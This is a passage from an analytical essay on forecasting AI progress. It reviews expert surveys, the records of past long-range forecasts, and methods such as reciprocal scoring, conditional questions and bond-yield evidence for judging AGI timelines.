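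In September, AI also produced a solution to another Millennium problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. By October, it had solved hundreds of other important open problems, according to Todd.

The respondents may have considered 2026 possible even though their median was 2054. A forecaster with a median 30 years away and a constant hazard rate gives the event about a 4.5% chance of happening in the first two years. If it did happen then, the forecast would be a serious miss but not an absurd one. Todd had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having original ideas.

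Sarma and colleagues cite LEAP's 2025 results, in which a quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 and another quarter gave it 30% or less.

### What the misses imply for HLMI

Researchers expected a wait of about 30 years in mathematics and it took two, so they were wrong by a factor of about 15. That factor can't simply be applied to the forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), because dividing the 24-year wait by 15 would have put its arrival in the middle of 2025.

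HLMI requires machines to do every task, so its arrival depends on the last task to be automated. Researchers surveyed in 2023 placed wiring a house among the tasks that would take longest, along with solving a Millennium problem and writing a machine learning paper. Solving a mathematical problem would help very little with the physical work of wiring. If progress on laundry and LEGO tasks is a better guide to progress on wiring than progress in mathematics is, the forecast for the physical part of HLMI could even be too early.

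The surveys also give little sign that researchers work out their HLMI dates from the milestones. Between the 2016 and 2019 surveys, the date for an AI-written bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, while the date for human-level AI barely changed. Between 2022 and 2023, dates for the 32 repeated tasks moved earlier by an average of only one year, while HLMI moved earlier by 13 years and FAOL by 48. So if a milestone forecast turns out to be wrong, we can't tell from that how the forecaster would change their HLMI date.

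The misses weaken the case for treating 2047 as an expert estimate of when AI will master intellectual work. Respondents put several of the hardest intellectual tasks decades away, and AI has now done them. A forecaster who relied on the survey should move the date for the intellectual part of HLMI much earlier and leave the date for the physical part roughly where it was. The date for HLMI as a whole then moves by less than one would expect from the mathematics result alone.

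How much AI's success in mathematics should shorten forecasts for robots depends on whether automated research would speed up other technology. In 2023, AI Impacts asked survey respondents about the argument that if AI did nearly all research, technology would advance more than ten times as fast within five years. Of the 299 people who judged it, 47% thought it unlikely to be right, 24% gave it about an even chance and 29% thought it likely. Someone who thinks it unlikely can accept every mathematical proof AI produced in 2026 and still expect a robot electrician to be decades away. For someone who thinks it likely, AI solving problems that mathematicians could not is evidence that the research speedup is close, and therefore that robots will arrive sooner too.

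## How earlier long-range forecasts turned out

The oldest milestone forecasts in the AI Impacts surveys date from 2016, so they can't show how accurate people are over twenty or thirty years. Older forecasts about politics, economies, technology and AI have had time to come true or fail.

### Why old forecasts are hard to score

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser looked for studies that had graded large collections of forecasts made ten or more years ahead. He found a few but concluded that it was difficult to learn much from them.

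Vague wording is one reason some earlier forecasts are hard to check. One 1964 forecast was that automation would advance by 2000 from "many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It isn't clear how many services count as many, or whether a machine that only plays chess has a high IQ. A numerical forecast is easier to check. In 1972, a forecaster predicted that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000, and the true figure was about 370.

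Old forecasts also rarely came with probabilities, which makes their calibration hard to judge. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is perfectly calibrated if they gave each one a 50% chance, but not if they gave each one 90%. There is usually no baseline to compare the results with either, and anyone can build up an excellent record with easy predictions, such as that the world's population will still be above five billion in ten years. Muehlhauser also found no sign that the people who ran or funded even the best-known studies later checked the forecasts, so the forecasters had little incentive to be accurate.

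Muehlhauser thought that the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research came closest to avoiding these problems. Most forecasts in Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, a tournament for American intelligence agencies, looked only one to six months ahead. Open Philanthropy published the project's chart of accuracy against the time left before a question closed. The chart shows roughly how often forecasters gave more than a 50% chance to what happened. About 375 days before closing, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance. Superforecasters did substantially better than chance, and about as well as they did at 125 days. He considers this compatible with a fairly slow decline over longer periods, but one year is much shorter than the twenty years a long-range forecast might cover.

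In an earlier project, Tetlock had asked 284 experts to forecast politics and economics up to 25 years ahead. He has said their accuracy fell toward chance by five years out, and people often repeat this as a general limit on forecasting. But his 2005 book about the project covered mostly forecasts of one to five years, because only a few of the 10-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had reached their target dates. Muehlhauser found a smaller decline in the published scores than he had expected.

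In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock and colleagues (2023) examined forecasts from 1988 and 1997 in which experts judged the risk of nuclear proliferation and border changes over 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. This may be because a weapons program takes years and leaves signs that a specialist can recognize, while a state can break up suddenly. Both kinds of event are rare, so someone who always predicted no change would have been right most of the time, as with many of Brooks's "no earlier than" predictions about robots.

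### Economic models at 10, 25 and 50 years

Economists can test long forecasts on much more data. Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, used 136 annual series, most running from the 1870s to 2020. The series covered ten variables, such as inflation and interest rates, each for 7 to 18 countries.

Lunsford and West gave each of six simple models the first 48 years of a series and had it forecast the average over the next 10, 25 and 50 years. They then moved forward one year and repeated this until the data ran out. Each forecast was a range that should contain the true average 68% of the time. The table shows how often the ranges from two of the models contained the true average, with the middle half of the results in brackets.

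| Type of series | Model | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tends to return to an average, such as GDP growth | Autoregressive: expects a gradual return to the average | 70% (61–80%) | 66% (53–78%) | 54% (28–80%) |
| Drifts, such as interest rates | Random walk: expects no change, with growing uncertainty | 70% (58–77%) | 72% (39–84%) | 78% (44–89%) |

Lunsford and West consider both models reasonably well calibrated at 10 and 25 years, although the results for drifting series vary a lot at 25 years. They found no model well calibrated at 50 years. Even 150 years of data provide few independent tests, because each series allows only about ten separate 10-year forecasts, four 25-year ones or two 50-year ones.

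Good calibration required wide ranges. One model treated each year in the drifting series as a separate draw around a fixed average. Its 25-year ranges were typically less than a sixth as wide as the random walk's, and they contained the true average only 9% of the time.

So honest 25-year forecasts of some things are possible, but these models need a long series of measurements, and none exists for AGI. Forecasters could use similar methods for the price of computing or the size of training runs, which have shorter records, but they would still have to judge how much computing AGI needs.

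### Novelists and futurists

People who predict inventions can't usually extrapolate a series either, so their record may be a better guide. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) reports a study that Karnofsky commissioned from the research group Arb. The study covered the nonfiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. Karnofsky chose them because they were famous for their stories, not for having predicted anything correctly.

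Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the three men's nonfiction, and graded the predictions it found. The table shows those that looked at least 30 years ahead. Many had no date, so Arb assumed they looked as far ahead as the same author's dated predictions did on average.

| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right without the unclear ones | Share right if the unclear ones count as wrong |
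|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky found Asimov's predictions impressive, Clarke's fairly good and Heinlein's bad. Asimov wrote in 1964 that by 2014 people would read documents on the screens of their phones, but he also expected ground vehicles to hover a foot or two above the road. Only 25 of the three writers' predictions were about what technology could do, hard to guess at the time and attached to a definite date. Of these, 11 were right, 7 wrong and 7 unclear.

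The programmer Dan Luu reached a much harsher verdict when he graded people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. He found that Kurzweil was right 7% of the time, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%. Several others made predictions too vague to score.

Much of the difference comes from whom they graded. Luu expected that his stricter rules would lower the novelists' scores substantially but still leave them well above his futurists. The rules also matter, because Luu counts a near miss as wrong while Karnofsky leaves it out. Luu also refuses to grade a statement that something "may well" happen, since nothing could prove it false, and he found several such statements among the predictions that Arb had marked as right. Arb was also too harsh at least once. One of Karnofsky's readers pointed out that it had marked Heinlein wrong for writing in 1949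 that space travel would come much sooner than fifty years, even though Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in 1961.

Kurzweil is the only person both of them discuss, and they disagree even about the same data. Volunteers had rated 105 of the predictions he made in 1999 about 2019, on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false). Of all the ratings, 12% were "true". But volunteers chose which predictions to rate, so Luu averaged the ratings for each prediction instead, and only three averages rounded to "true". Kurzweil did badly by both measures, though averaging is a strict test because a single rating near "false" can keep a prediction's average from rounding to "true".

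Luu and Karnofsky also had different questions, since Luu asked whether people should believe a futurist's statements as written, while Karnofsky asked whether thoughtful people could say anything useful about the distant future. For Karnofsky's purpose, being right about 40% of the time on surprising claims is quite good. That hit rate is a serious failing only when the forecaster claims to be nearly certain. Karnofsky cites a review of *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book of forecasts by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, which judged about 45% of them accurate. Muehlhauser interprets Kahn and Wiener as having been 90% to 95% confident. If they gave every forecast 90%, their average Brier score would be 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by giving each one 50%.

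Luu found that the better predictors knew their subjects in detail and studied their own mistakes. The programmer Steve Yegge, for example, made nine predictions about computing, most of them for the next five to ten years, and got about half right. But Luu picked the successful predictors from memory, so some of them may just have been lucky.

Pessimists did no better than optimists in Luu's informal check. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. When that didn't happen, he changed "1970s" to "1970s and 1980s".

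### Early claims about AI

AI's reputation for failed predictions comes mainly from a few of its founders. In 1957, Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that within a generation, "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would start an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970, he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994.

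In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the original sources and found that people often exaggerate how optimistic early AI forecasts were. For example, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky in 1970 as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article had many other mistakes, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

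Simon's most famous prediction, from 1960, was that machines would be capable within twenty years of "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser points out that Simon expected people to keep an advantage in some jobs, especially those involving rough surroundings or meeting other people face to face. This makes the prediction weaker than one of HLMI, which requires machines to be better and cheaper at everything. The claim about what machines would be capable of was still plainly wrong in 1980. But Simon's list of jobs that would suit people best has held up well, and it anticipated Moravec's paradox by almost thirty years.

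A survey from the same period suggests that the field generally expected human-level AI to take much longer than a decade. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists said when they expected computers with adult human intelligence. About 27% answered within 20 years, 32% answered 20 to 50 years, and 42% answered more than 50 years. If the answers in the middle group were evenly spread, the median date was about 2014, roughly four decades away, which was also too early.

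Skeptics also made mistakes. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat Kasparov in 1997. That summer, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go, but it took 19. In 2004, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of something very hard to program. Driverless taxis now make that turn every day.

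Other skeptics were right, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who attacked the early optimism at its height. Muehlhauser thinks he would probably have found Dreyfus convincing at the time. With so few examples, a writer can make either side look foolish by choosing which ones to include.

### Ninety-five predictions

A larger collection of forecasts should be harder to cherry-pick. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analyzed a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI.

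To compare the predictions, Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He used the midpoint if someone gave a range, the year itself if someone gave a year with a 50% chance, and the median for a group of experts. When someone had predicted something slightly less or much more capable than human-level AI, he used their date unchanged.

Armstrong and Sotala reported four main results:

- Experts disagreed widely, and gaps of fifty years between their dates were common.
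- People favored dates 16 to 25 years away. These made up 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert ones (39%).
- Fifteen predictions had already failed, and their waiting times looked much like everyone else's.
- People did not tend to predict AI for the end of their own lives. Of 55 predictions where it was possible to estimate the person's life expectancy, only 12 (22%) came within five years of it.

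The last result came from a test of the "Maes–Garreau law", the idea that people hope AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. AI Impacts later found almost no correlation (−0.017) between people's ages and how long they expected to wait for AI, which supports Armstrong and Sotala's result.

The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the database recorded how each person had reached their date, with "expert authority" as one possible entry, but not whether the person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently counted the 62 predictions with that entry as experts' and the other 33 as non-experts'. Kurzweil, Moravec, Brooks and two others appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and attributed the mistake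 to a misunderstanding about what the data meant.

Armstrong then recounted the predictions using AI Impacts' classification of the people who had made them:

| Group | Human-level AI 10 to 25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but they differ. These differences don't show that any group is more accurate, since human-level AI had not arrived.

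The database had other weaknesses. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, its researchers cut the 95 entries to 65, mostly by removing duplicates, repeated predictions by the same person and whole surveys that the database had counted as one prediction. They also questioned the use of midpoints. Someone who expects AI "in about 100 years" and someone who expects it "within about 100 years" probably mean nearly the same thing, but the midpoint rule could put them 50 years apart. Forecasts from people who talk to one another also aren't independent evidence, and Muehlhauser notes that about 70% of the individual forecasts he looked at came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

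### Errors that are visible and errors that aren't

The fifteen failed predictions are weaker evidence than they seem. Only predictions for dates before 2012 could have failed by 2012, so the failed ones necessarily had fairly short waiting times. A 1970 prediction that AI would arrive in 2070 could not have been among them, however bad its reasoning was.

The 1972 survey shows how this affects a track record. Everyone who answered "within 20 years" had been proved wrong by the end of 1992, and everyone who answered "20 to 50 years" by the end of 2022. Nobody could yet score the other answers. Every answer that had come due was therefore too early, which would be true whether AGI was going to arrive in 2030 or 2300.

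When AGI arrives, every forecast that gave a later date will be shown wrong at once. If it comes in 2030, a forecast of 2015 will have been 15 years too early, and a forecast of 2100 will have been 70 years too late. For milestones that AI has already reached, such as proving a famous conjecture, we can already see which forecasts were too late. A fair comparison of optimists and pessimists needs to include both milestones that AI has reached and those it hasn't.

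The people whose predictions survive in books and databases are also atypical. Someone who expects AI in 200 years has less exciting news to announce than someone who expects it soon, and may never mention it. In AI Impacts' comparison, surveys gave dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people, though the difference ranged from two years earlier to 23 years later. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* warns that collectors can add to the problem by recording claims that AI will exist by some date while ignoring claims that it won't. It estimates that such biases move the median by less than a decade.

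A larger bias may come from optimists being more likely to enter the field. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* suggests this could make experts' forecasts decades too early. In the table above, the researchers working on AGI expected it soonest, which fits this explanation. But they could also have expected it sooner because they understood it better, so the table can't measure the bias.

### Applying the record to forecasts made now

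Many people conclude from this history that forecasters always put AGI twenty years away. Sarma and colleagues list this among the known problems with expert forecasts, but caution that the evidence comes from a limited dataset. In AI Impacts' version of the data, the year of a prediction correlated only weakly (0.13) with how long the forecaster expected to wait. A weak correlation is what we would see if the predicted date kept moving back, but most of the predictions came from a single twenty-year period, so they could hardly have shown a long-term trend.

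The larger surveys since then don't fit the pattern of a forecast date that keeps receding while the expected wait stays the same. In AI Impacts' surveys, the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell from 45 years in 2016 to 24 in 2023.

Repeatedly predicting the same wait isn't always a mistake, either. Someone who assumes a constant hazard rate with a median wait of 20 years should still say "20 years" after a decade without AGI. The whole period since 1956 does count against that assumption, because a 20-year median throughout would have given only about a 9% chance of going 70 years without AGI. This is decent evidence that the early hazard rate was lower, but it doesn't rule out a higher rate now that computers are much more powerful.

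Adding a fixed number of years to every AI forecast to correct for past hype would be wrong. The overly early predictions were all about the same event, so fifteen failures don't count as fifteen separate tests. The most extreme predictions also came from a small group. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* finds that the few public predictions from before 1980 were unusually optimistic, but the answers to the 1972 survey were not.

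The evidence of overconfidence is stronger, because it comes from several fields and from people on both sides. It suggests giving wider ranges, so that someone with a median of 2060 would put a higher probability on early arrival, and someone with a median of 2029 would put a higher probability on late arrival. Armstrong and Sotala reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. Experts do best when they get quick feedback on repeated tasks, and someone who predicts the date of AGI has neither. They also thought people could estimate how long hard work takes much better than how long a new insight takes. Their example of an insight nobody could date was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They guessed from the problem's age that a proof was probably not close, and said any forecast would need very wide error bars. Alpöge proved the hypothesis with Claude 14 years later, in November 2026.

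LEAP and the AI Impacts surveys avoid some faults of earlier forecasts by defining their targets and asking for probabilities, so later judges will have less to argue about than Luu and Karnofsky did. But stating a probability doesn't make it accurate, and Luu criticized Cotra's biological anchors for this reason. The model's probability of transformative AI by 2100 ranged from 34% to 88% depending on the price of computation after 2025, and he thought the price estimate was little more than a guess by someone outside the chip industry.

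Cotra's critic made a reasonable general point, but her forecast went wrong on algorithms rather than prices, and she had named a third input, the horizon length, as her biggest uncertainty. If a forecaster and her critic both miss the input that will matter most, varying only the inputs they worry about will give a range that is too narrow.

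## Testing a forecast before its date arrives

Nobody can grade a forecast of AGI in 2060 until AGI arrives or 2060 passes. Researchers have tried several ways to get evidence sooner, such as paying forecasters to predict one another's forecasts, looking for probabilities that contradict each other, and using government bond prices to infer what investors expect.

### Predicting other forecasters

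People forecast more carefully when someone is going to score them. For questions that nobody can settle soon, *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes scoring people on how well they predict the forecasts of another skilled group. If the other group is trying to get the answer right, the best way to predict its forecast is usually to work out the right answer.

They tested this on questions that would soon have answers. In early June 2021, they asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for June 30, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. They randomly divided people into three groups, each with five prizes of $100:

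- One group's prizes went to the people closest to the true answers.
- Another group's prizes went to the people closest to a panel of superforecasters.
- The control group's prizes went to people drawn at random.

On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for people scored on the truth, −0.52 for people scored on the panel's forecasts and −0.34 for the control group. Chance could easily explain the difference between the first two groups, but not the control group's worse result. On a second measure, which covered the whole range each person gave, people scored on the truth did slightly better. Reciprocal scoring therefore made people more accurate than the control group, and almost as accurate as ordinary scoring did.

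But the questions looked less than a month ahead, and the superforecasters were the most accurate group in the experiment, so their forecasts were a good standard for scoring the others. Nobody knows whether a panel's forecast of AGI is a good standard. Suppose a forecaster believes that AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2040 but expects the other panel's median to be 35%. She will score best by answering 35%. If everyone reasons this way, a mistaken forecast can persist even when many forecasters privately disagree with it.

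A second study by Karger and colleagues shows how this could happen. In the summer of 2020, two separate teams of about a dozen proven forecasters predicted American deaths from COVID-19, with and without 13 possible policies. Each person's bonus depended on how close they came to the other team's median. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But their combined median for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was nearly 379,000. Their median for 2021 was about 110,000, and almost three times that many Americans had died before October of that year. Anyone who had foreseen the actual numbers would presumably have earned less by reporting them. In a survey afterward, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief.

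Private information creates a similar problem. A forecaster who knows something that the other team doesn't has an incentive to leave it out of her answer. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams, because if each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%. Large teams help when the fact is in an obscure article, but not when it concerns an unreleased AI model that only its developer's employees have seen.

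Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, proposed using reciprocal scoring for long-range risks but acknowledged that the gains might be limited to forecasts of one to five years.

### Letting a panel decide

LEAP settles some of its questions, including the one about AGI, by a vote of its panelists. A vote can settle even a vague question, such as whether progress has been "rapid". The organizers can then score everyone's forecasts of the vote, though such forecasts are easy to misread.

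In 2025, LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. It asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would then choose each description as the best match. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, and the Forecasting Research Institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, pointed out that a share of votes isn't a probability. A candidate who is forecast to get 55% of the vote might have a 90% chance of winning. The blogger titotal took the argument to the institute, which had corrected the report by December 2, less than two weeks after Bouchard raised the problem. According to the corrected report, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid description.

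An expert's probability of rapid progress can be far from the share of the panel she expects to choose "rapid". Suppose she gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. The average share she expects is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15% = 22.5%, more than twice her probability of the event. Her best answer is that average if the penalty is the square of the error, but 15%, the more likely share, if the penalty is the size of the error. Few people filling in a long survey will work this out, so it is hard to know what the 23% measures.

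Bouchard also objected that respondents had no option below the slow scenario, which already had AI doing about half of all eight-hour freelance programming jobs and robots loading dishwashers in some homes. A report co-author replied that "best matching" covered slower progress too, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened.

LEAP's 2026 question about AGI asks for the probability of a majority vote instead of a share, which still isn't quite the probability of AGI. If a respondent thinks the panel would recognize AGI 95% of the time and would declare it falsely 10% of the time, then:

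probability of a yes vote = 0.95 × p + 0.10 × (1 − p)

where p is her probability of AGI. An answer of 80% then implies a p of about 82%, so the difference hardly matters. But an answer of 12% implies a p of only about 2%. Panel votes are therefore least reliable for measuring how likely people think an early arrival is. Asking for both the probability of the event and the probability of the vote would fix this, although only the second answer could be scored.

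### Looking for contradictions

Some forecasts can't all be right, whatever happens. If someone gives AGI a 30% chance by 2040 and a 20% chance by 2050, at least one of the numbers is wrong, because AGI that arrives by 2040 has also arrived by 2050. It is even possible to show that another forecast will get a better Brier score. Changing both numbers to 25% lowers the total penalty in every case:

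| When AGI arrives | Score for 30% and 20% | Score for 25% and 25% |
|---|---|---|
| By 2040 | 1.130 | 1.125 |
| Between 2040 and 2050 | 0.730 | 0.625 |
| After 2050 or never | 0.130 | 0.125 |

Most contradictions are harder to spot. Suppose a forecaster gives these four answers:

- AI will be able to replace a company's human AI researchers by 2030: 50%
- AGI by 2040, if that happens: 80%
- AGI by 2040, if it doesn't: 10%
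- AGI by 2040: 30%

A forecaster might put the chance of automated research at 50%, the chance of AGI by 2040 at 80% with it and 10% without it, and the overall chance of AGI by 2040 at 30%. Her first three answers imply an overall chance of 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 10% = 45%, not 30%. She can make her answers consistent by raising the overall chance to 45%, lowering the chance of automated research to about 29%, or lowering the 80% to 50%. The check shows that she hasn't settled on at least one of these probabilities, but it doesn't show which one she should change.

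Asking one question in different wordings can reveal the same kind of problem. Bouchard cites a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in which people estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when they answered with a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning. The second figure is 750,000 times smaller, so at least one wording was a very poor way to find out what people believed.

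Contradictions in a group's results are harder to interpret, because each member may be consistent. For example, AI Impacts asked different people about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL), so the gap between the two dates doesn't show that any one researcher held both views.

Consistency is a weak test. Someone who gives AGI a 1% chance by 2100 and less than that by every earlier date will pass, and so will someone who is certain it will arrive next year. The check is most useful for finding mistakes in detailed models and long questionnaires, where people rarely compare every answer with all the others.

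### Linking a near event to a distant one

Under the corrected version of that forecast, which gives a 45% chance of AGI by 2040, the forecaster should raise her estimate to 80% if AI can replace human AI researchers by 2030 and lower it to 10% if it can't. This assumes that she learns nothing else relevant in the meantime. Another forecaster might also give automated research a 50% chance by 2030, but put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 35% if that happens and 25% if it doesn't. His overall forecast would be 30%, and learning the outcome in 2030 would move it by only five points.

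So the near event is a good test of her view but a poor test of his, even though they agree on how likely it is. Writing down the conditional forecasts in advance also makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. If automated research arrives in 2029 and she leaves her forecast at 45%, people can ask why she no longer stands by the 80% she gave for that case. But nobody can score the 80% before 2040 unless AGI arrives first, and nobody can ever score it if automated research doesn't arrive by 2030.

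In a 2025 pilot study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute used conditional questions to find out why people disagree about automated research. They surveyed 8 people with experience in AI or AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters. The main question was whether the pace of AI progress would triple, which they defined as effective compute growing as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

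| Median forecast | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Progress triples in speed | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI beats human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

The condition narrows the gap between the two groups from 12 points to 2.5, so much of their disagreement was apparently about whether AI would get that good. Both groups said they would learn little from AI beating people at day-long research tasks, because many of them already expected that by 2027.

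The groups also disagreed about what would follow when the study asked about four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' medians were all above 18%, and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. The gap didn't close even when the groups assumed a tenfold acceleration. An AI system that passed the month-long test might therefore settle an argument about research but do little to resolve the one about its effects. The study had 18 participants, some of whom disagreed by several orders of magnitude, so another sample could easily have given different medians.

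Readers can easily mistake a correlation in a conditional forecast for cause and effect. Karger and colleagues give the example of mask mandates. Governments are most likely to impose them when many people are dying, so a forecaster can expect more deaths in a year with a mandate even if she is sure that mandates save lives.

A pause in AI development could produce the same pattern. Suppose there is an even chance that AI progress is fast or slow, and that governments impose a pause 40% of the time if it is fast but only 5% of the time if it is slow. The chance of AGI by 2040 is then:

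| | Without a pause | With a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 90% | 60% |
| Slow progress | 10% | 5% |
| Overall | 41% | 54% |

A pause in AI development would make AGI less likely whether progress is fast or slow. But a forecaster should give AGI a higher probability if there is a pause than if there isn't, because a pause would be a sign of fast progress. When Karger and colleagues ask about a policy's effect, they tell forecasters to imagine that the policy starts immediately and nothing else changes.

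### What interest rates show

Investors have money at stake, so the prices they pay may reveal what they expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that anyone who expects transformative AI soon should also expect high real interest rates, meaning interest rates after inflation. Their argument uses a standard equation from the economics of growth:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the economy's growth rate. ρ is how much people discount the future, which includes the chance that they won't be alive to enjoy it. σ is how strongly people want to spread their spending evenly over time.

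If people expect to be much richer in ten years, they have little reason to save now and may prefer to borrow. Borrowers then have to offer higher rates to attract savings. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Expecting a catastrophe has a similar effect, because people have less reason to save if they may not live to use the money. A 5% yearly chance of extinction would add about five percentage points to ρ, and so to the interest rate.

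At the end of 2022, the real rate on 30-year American government bonds was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or the market was badly wrong. If the market was wrong, people who expected AI soon could profit by betting that rates would rise. To support the equation, they showed that higher real rates had tended to come before faster growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. The data covered only a few decades and the periods overlapped, so they were much less informative than the number of points on the graphs suggested. Evidence that the risk of death affects interest rates is more indirect. For example, people in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy.

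Those rates of 31% apply only if investors are certain. If they are unsure, the effect is much smaller, because a bond is still worth having in case nothing dramatic happens. Suppose an extra dollar in 30 years will be worthless to its owner if growth has exploded or humanity has died out, and that otherwise the economy carries on as usual. If the combined chance of those two outcomes is p, the price of a 30-year bond falls by a fraction p, and its yearly yield rises by −ln(1 − p)/30.

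| Chance of explosive growth or extinction within 30 years | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 points |
| 30% | 1.2 points |
| 50% | 2.3 points |
| 80% | 5.4 points |

Interest rates move by one or two percentage points for many reasons unrelated to AGI. Low rates are therefore decent evidence that investors aren't close to certain of a transformation, but weak evidence about whether they give it a 5% or a 25% chance. The yield on a 30-year bond also can't help distinguish a forecast of AGI in 2070 from one in 2170, because both dates fall after the bond matures.

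Real rates have also risen. 金融界's *AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率，全球经济与股市繁荣面临“资本稀缺”考验* (2026) reported in August that the American 30-year real rate had passed 3%, close to its highest since 2008. If AI accounted for the whole rise since 2022, the formula above would imply that investors now put the chance of a transformation at roughly one in three.

Expectations of an AI transformation almost certainly didn't account for the whole rise in real rates. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, connects high real rates with heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued nearly $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, about twice as much as in all of 2025. Such borrowing can raise rates even if bond buyers don't expect unusual growth. A strategist quoted by Yasmin (2026), in *Bond market may be pricing AI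 productivity gains as yields rise*, thinks investors may be expecting a productivity boom. According to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026), analysts at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term rates to AI, mostly through expectations of growth. Applying that share to the rise in the real rate since 2022 would reduce the implied chance of a transformation to about 8%.

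The economist Robin Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames high long-term interest rates on government debt instead. He notes that these rates barely moved when AI shares fell sharply in early November. That counts against the idea that AI companies' borrowing is keeping rates high, though one bad week for AI shares might not change anyone's view of the next 30 years.

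### Bond yields when new models come out

To separate AI from other influences, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examined how American bond yields moved around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If good news about AI raised expected growth, the equation would predict higher yields. Instead, long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and were still lower about six weeks later.

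The study compared the fall in bond yields around the releases with changes around 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. Measured from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after, a fall this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time, after allowing for the number of bonds tested. With 30 days on each side, it would occur 13% of the time, so the evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. The fall was concentrated around the 17 release dates on which the Metaculus forecast for AGI moved earlier.

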